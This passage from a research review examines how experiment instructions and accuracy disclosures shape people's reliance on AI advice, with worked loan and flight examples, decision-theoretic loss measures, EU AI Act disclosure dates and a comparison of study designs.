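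The second check uses the people who did not consider themselves experts. They read the same praise but didn't accept more advice, as they should have if the praise simply made people more willing to accept it. This is evidence against a general wish to please the researchers. The text could still have affected the two groups differently. For example, someone confident about money might like the idea of an adviser who speaks only when it matters, while someone less confident might find it worrying.

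For the third check, Wolczynski and colleagues compared how confident people were in the AI. This check is the most convincing of the three because it uses everyone's answers and measures what the praise should have changed. On the first two decisions, before any abstention, average confidence in the AI's recommendations was 78.0 out of 100 in the group with the "high-value" text and 78.9 in the other. The stronger claim apparently didn't improve people's opinion of the advice, but it could still have affected their behaviour, since trust and reliance can change separately.

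Wolczynski and colleagues accept that they can't rule out an effect of the instructions that appears only among experts and only once the AI has abstained. They argue that this would no longer be a rival explanation, because they define the treatment as the instructions and the experience together. That is a fair defense of their own claim, but a company that wants its AI to abstain needs to know whether the benefit depends on telling users that the remaining advice is especially good.

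A further experiment could find out by varying the text and the AI's behaviour separately:

| | AI always advises | AI sometimes abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text: "The AI may give a recommendation" | Group A | Group B |
| Text praising selective advice | Group C | Group D |

If experts in group C accept more advice than those in group A, the praise increases acceptance even without abstention. If experts in group B accept more than those in group A, abstention increases acceptance even without the praise. If only group D accepts more than group A, the effect requires both. The researchers could also ask the experts at the end what they thought the study was meant to show, as Woodley and colleagues did. If experts in group D who didn't guess the hypothesis still accept more advice, a wish to please the researchers is an unlikely explanation.

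## What a neutral description leaves uncontrolled, and the alternatives

Two people who read the same neutral description can expect very different things of the system. One may think of a chatbot that gave them a wrong answer yesterday, and the other of software that beats them at chess.

### Different expectations behind the same words

Random assignment keeps the comparison between groups fair, but participants' varied expectations add noise, so the researcher needs a larger sample to detect the same effect. Stating an accuracy figure would remove only some of this noise. In the speed-dating experiment, people who read the same figure still differed greatly in how often they switched to the model's answer.

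Differences in what participants expect are harder to correct for in comparisons between studies. The invented training session changed the decisions only of people who expected the AI to be 80% accurate. If half of the participants expect 80%, the training makes half of them switch to the AI's answer. If another team repeats the study a few years later, when most people expect 95% and only a fifth still expect 80%, the training makes only a fifth switch. The second team would probably report that the original result had failed to replicate, even though the training and the instructions were the same.

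Nobody knows how often this happens. Raees and Papangelis found that attempts to improve appropriate reliance helped in seven of the papers they reviewed, backfired in five and had no clear effect in six. Differences in expectations, tasks or treatments could each explain some of the disagreement. Twenty of the 22 papers studied novices, so we know especially little about how professionals' expectations would change the results.

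A neutral description is still defensible if the researcher only wants to compare groups within one study. Anyone who wants to generalise from the *level* of reliance should at least report who took part, when, and exactly what they read.

### When a choice counts as a mistake

Researchers often conclude from these experiments that people rely on AI irrationally. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that most researchers who do so lack the grounds for it. A choice counts as flawed only if a rational person with the same information could have worked out a better one. Participants therefore need to know which answers they can give, how the researcher will score them, and enough about the AI to work out how likely its advice is to be right. Whether a choice was flawed doesn't depend on whether the answer turned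 out to be correct, just as taking an umbrella when rain is forecast isn't a mistake if it stays dry.

Hullman and colleagues applied this standard to 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. In 39 of them, researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information in at least one condition.

Suppose someone judges loan applications correctly 65% of the time and gets advice from an AI that is right 75% of the time. If they make their mistakes independently, 100 applications will divide up roughly like this:

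- both are right on 49;
- only the AI is right on 26;
- only the person is right on 16;
- both are wrong on 9.

The person and the AI disagree on 42 applications, and the AI is right on 26 of these, or 62%. If the person can't tell good advice from bad, they should follow all of it and score 75.

Now suppose that nobody has told them how accurate the AI is, and that they reasonably believe it to be 60%. In a disagreement, an AI like that would be right only

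0.60 × 0.35 ÷ (0.60 × 0.35 + 0.40 × 0.65) = 45%

of the time. They should therefore keep their own answer every time, and they will score 65. A researcher who knows the AI's true accuracy will see ten lost points and call it under-reliance. But the person reasoned correctly from what they believed, and had been given no reason to believe anything else. Hullman and colleagues call this prior loss, meaning the performance people lose because their starting beliefs differ from the ones the researcher used to define the best choice. They distinguish it from the losses that occur when people misread the information, draw the wrong conclusion from it, or choose badly given what they have concluded.

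### Wrong amount or wrong cases

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* offers a way to measure some of these losses. Its benchmark is the score of a rational decision-maker who sees everything the participant sees, including the participant's first answer and the AI's advice, and picks whichever of the two is more likely to be right.

To make the benchmark differ from simply following the AI, suppose the loan applications come in two recognisable kinds. Of the 42 disagreements, 22 concern routine applications, and the AI is right on 18 of them. The other 20 concern unusual applications, and the AI is right on only 8. A rational decision-maker who knows this follows the AI on the routine applications, keeps the person's answer on the unusual ones, and scores 49 + 18 + 12 = 79.

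A real person can fall short of 79 in two ways:

- Reliance loss is what they lose by following the AI in too many or too few disagreements. It is the benchmark minus the best score possible for someone who follows the AI as often as they do.
- Discrimination loss is what they lose by following it in the wrong disagreements. It is that best possible score minus their actual score.

| What the person does in the 42 disagreements | Expected score | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
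|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps own answer | 65 | 14 | 0 |
| Always follows the AI | 75 | 4 | 0 |
| Follows the AI in 22, chosen at random | 70.2 | 0 | 8.8 |
| Follows the AI in 11, chosen at random | 67.6 | 7 | 4.4 |

(The framework also divides each loss by the four points that separate the benchmark from the better of the two simple policies, always following the AI and never following it. This puts different experiments on a common scale.)

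The person in the top row believes that the AI is 60% accurate and has a reliance loss of 14 points. An accuracy statement could recover ten of these points by persuading them to follow the AI. It would not help the person in the third row, who already follows the AI as often as they should but needs to know that it is weaker on unusual applications.

Researchers can't tell from the two losses what people believed about the AI, though. Someone who knew the AI was 75% accurate but was always 90% sure of their own answers would also be in the top row. To find out whether people lost points because they misjudged the AI or because they were overconfident in their own answers, the researcher has to state the AI's accuracy or ask people what they assumed it was.

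*A Decision Theoretic Framework* reanalyzes three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission test questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The original paper attributed the lack of benefit from explanations to over-reliance. The new analysis confirms that people followed the AI too often, but finds that this hurt their performance very little. Following it on the wrong questions hurt their performance far more, and a better sense of the AI's overall accuracy would hardly have helped them.

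In the second, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Those who read the AI's accuracy had a similar reliance loss to those who saw a heatmap of the words behind its verdict, but a smaller discrimination loss. The accuracy figure was the same for every review, but it can still reduce discrimination loss because people can use it to judge when they are unsure enough to switch to the AI's verdict.

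In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who gave their own answer before seeing the AI's came closer to the right amount of reliance, but were slightly worse at choosing when to rely on it. The two-stage task may therefore affect both losses.

The sizes of these losses are uncertain. The main analysis treats the rational decision-maker as if they had learned the right choice from the very cases in the data, which makes the benchmark too high. A cruder benchmark that avoids this problem led to the same conclusions.

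### Why an accuracy figure may not be enough

Stating the AI's accuracy doesn't always give people enough information either. Hullman and colleagues describe a hypothetical experiment in which people decide whether to book flights. They are told that an AI predicts delays with 80% accuracy and that they will lose 50 cents for booking a delayed flight or turning down a punctual one, but not how common delays are.

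Suppose the AI is right about 80% of delayed flights and 80% of punctual ones, and it predicts that a flight will be delayed. If half of all flights are late, the chance of a delay is 80%, and people should turn the flight down. If only 10% are late, the chance is 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.18) = 31%, and they should book it despite the prediction. Participants who disagree about how common delays are will make opposite choices, and both may be right given what they believe. The experimenter could fix this by saying how often flights are late, or by giving the AI's accuracy for each kind of prediction.

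Participants may not read, understand or believe even complete instructions. Hullman and colleagues point out that any test for a particular bias also tests whether participants understood the task.

For many research questions none of this matters. The physicians studied by Vinas and colleagues followed the AI's useless labels, whether or not it was rational to do so. But to call this a bias, we would need to know how much weight was too much, and that depends on what the physicians assumed about the classification. A physician who assumed that somebody had tested it on thousands of patients should still have given it some weight after seeing 60 patients.

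### Accuracy claims outside the laboratory

Real systems often come with claims about their accuracy, and an experiment that leaves out these claims may not predict how people will use those systems. In the European Union, the AI Act will make some of these claims compulsory for high-risk AI systems, such as certain systems that assess job applicants or borrowers. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's official online text, requires these systems to come with instructions for use that state the accuracy the provider found in testing and that users can expect, the metrics behind it, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe how well the system performs for particular groups of people.

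This duty does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set new dates for it:

- 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's own list of high-risk uses;
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they fall under EU product-safety law.

A system already on the market by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Many people will therefore keep using high-risk systems that aren't required to come with a statement of their accuracy.

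It is also unclear what a good statement will look like. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), a paper from a Brussels think tank, calls the law's broad scope a central challenge because high-risk systems use many techniques for many purposes. Providers of two loan systems might each report an honest accuracy figure but use different metrics and applicants, so a bank could not compare the figures.

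The compulsory instructions are addressed to deployers, the organisations or professionals who use a system. A bank may receive the accuracy figure and never show it to the loan officer who reads the AI's recommendations. An experiment with a neutral description better matches that loan officer's situation. But a researcher who wants to know how people will respond to the instructions has to show them the instructions.

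### Choosing among good and bad systems

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, tested what disclosure does when some of the available systems are bad. Their 330 participants each made 30 decisions about skin cancer images, loan applications and hotel reviews. They could make each decision themselves or hand it over to one of ten simulated AI systems. They earned £0.10 for every correct answer and learned after each decision whether it was right.

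The good systems were right 90% of the time and the bad ones only 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw a label on each system giving its accuracy as around 65% or 90%. Every system with a low label was bad, but a third of the bad systems had a high label, like products that do well in tests and fail in use. The remaining participants saw both the label and a rating of the data behind each system, which identified the bad systems with high labels.

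The researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own. The numbers of good and bad systems show when such a person should delegate:

| Bad systems out of ten | Chance that a random system gives the right answer | Chance that a system with a high label does |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% |

The labels should lead someone who would otherwise decide alone to delegate only when six systems are bad. With three bad systems, delegating is the better choice even without labels, and with nine, deciding alone is better even with labels.

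The accuracy labels had no measurable effect on how often people delegated, even with six bad systems, but they did affect which systems people chose. People avoided many of the bad systems when they saw labels, whereas without them they picked bad systems about as often as if they had chosen at random. The labels raised people's earnings by the equivalent of 1.2 more right answers out of ten when three systems were bad and 0.8 when six were. With nine bad systems the gain was only about 0.3, which could be due to chance.

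Most experiments on AI advice offer participants a single system, so they can't measure whether an accuracy figure helps people choose between systems. A figure that barely changes reliance in these experiments may still be useful for that choice.

The fully informed participants all had nine bad systems and could identify the one good system every time. Unless they thought they were right more than 90% of the time, they should have delegated everything. They delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, which lost them about five right answers out of 30. Because these participants had the information they needed, Erlei and colleagues can call this under-reliance with more confidence than for the other groups. The researchers suggest that people were overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted the AI, but the experiment can't tell these explanations apart. This group had only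 30 people, and nobody tested full disclosure with fewer bad systems.

The experiment also suggests that experience won't reliably even out people's expectations. Participants overestimated the number of bad systems when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine. Their estimates did not improve significantly over time, although they saw the result of every decision. But learning was difficult, because a new set of ten systems appeared each round and people learned about a system only if they used it.

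### Comparing the designs

A researcher who is unhappy with a neutral description has several alternatives:

| Design | What it controls | What it costs | A question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral description | The researcher's own influence on expectations | Nobody knows what participants assumed | What do people do when told only that an AI is advising them? |
| True accuracy statement | The information people start with | The figure itself changes reliance | Do people make good use of an AI whose accuracy they know? |
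| Practice with feedback | The experience people start with | It takes time and also teaches people about themselves | How do people rely on a system they have used before? |
| Asking for expectations beforehand | Nothing, but it measures what people believe | The question may change their behaviour | Do people under-rely because they underestimate the AI? |
| Varying the description | Whether the result depends on the wording | It needs many more participants | Does a treatment work whatever people have read? |
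| False statement with debriefing | The stated accuracy, separately from the real one | It deceives participants | What does the claim do by itself? |

If researchers tell participants how accurate the system is, the figure has to be its accuracy on the cases participants will see. For the hotel reviews that Schemmer and colleagues selected, that would have been 50%, not the classifier's overall 86%. Researchers should also tell participants how often each answer is the correct one and how they will be paid. This design is the natural choice for researchers who want to call people's decisions irrational, but they can't use it to learn what accuracy participants would have assumed without the figure.

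Practice narrows the differences between people's expectations but doesn't remove them. By the counting rule, someone who expects 90% accuracy as firmly as if they had seen twenty cases will expect 87% after watching the AI get eight out of ten right. Someone who started at 70%, as if they had seen only two cases, will expect 78%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to about 8. Everyone should see the same practice record, or luck will create new differences. Feedback on people's own answers can also raise their reliance, as it did in the speed-dating experiment.

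More help during practice doesn't always improve how people work with an AI. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, had people guess which city a photograph showed, with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%. After practice without any support, only 29% of the people whose AI was underconfident noticed this, and only 26% of those whose AI was overconfident. In a second experiment, participants received feedback during practice and were also told that the AI's confidence was too low or too high. About three-quarters noticed, but participants also trusted the AI's answers less. Those with the overconfident AI rejected more of its good advice, so they gained no more from working with it than people without the support. Li and colleagues combined the feedback with the disclosure,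 so we don't know which caused the distrust.

Asking people what they expect lets the researcher check each person's choices against that person's beliefs. In the loan example, someone who says 60% and keeps their own answers is acting consistently, while someone who says 75% and does the same probably overrates themselves. To give people a reason to answer honestly, Hullman and colleagues recommend paying them by a proper scoring rule, under which an honest answer earns the most on average. One such rule pays a bonus of $1 minus the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the AI is right, 0 if it is wrong). Someone who thinks the AI has a 70% chance of being right can expect to earn 79 cents by saying 70%, 75 cents by saying 90%, and 70 cents by saying 100%.

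If asking participants beforehand how accurate they expect the AI to be might change how they use it, as it did in the lie-detection experiment, the researcher can ask only a random half of them, or ask a separate group from the same population. The separate group's answers show only the average expectation and its spread, not what any particular participant in the main experiment believed. But asking a separate group doesn't affect the main experiment and costs little, so it is probably the best addition to a study that uses a neutral description.

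Varying the description addresses the worry about generality most directly, but it requires many more participants. Suppose a treatment raises acceptance of advice by ten percentage points after a neutral text and has no effect after praise. Detecting the difference between these effects takes about four times as many participants as detecting a ten-point effect with two groups. If the two-group study needs 580 people, the larger one needs roughly 2,300. The larger study makes sense when a company or regulator has to choose between descriptions, or when a treatment has worked in one study and failed in another.

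False statements let a researcher attach any accuracy figure to any advice, as Boyd and colleagues did with their face-recognition task. Participants learn the truth in a debriefing, but only after making decisions based on a lie, and some may be less willing to believe the next researcher. The design is also poor at detecting irrational behaviour, because someone who reads that an AI is 90% accurate and follows its bad advice may be responding reasonably to that figure. The speed-dating experiment avoided false statements by giving figures that were true of other dates, though these could still mislead people about the advice they received.
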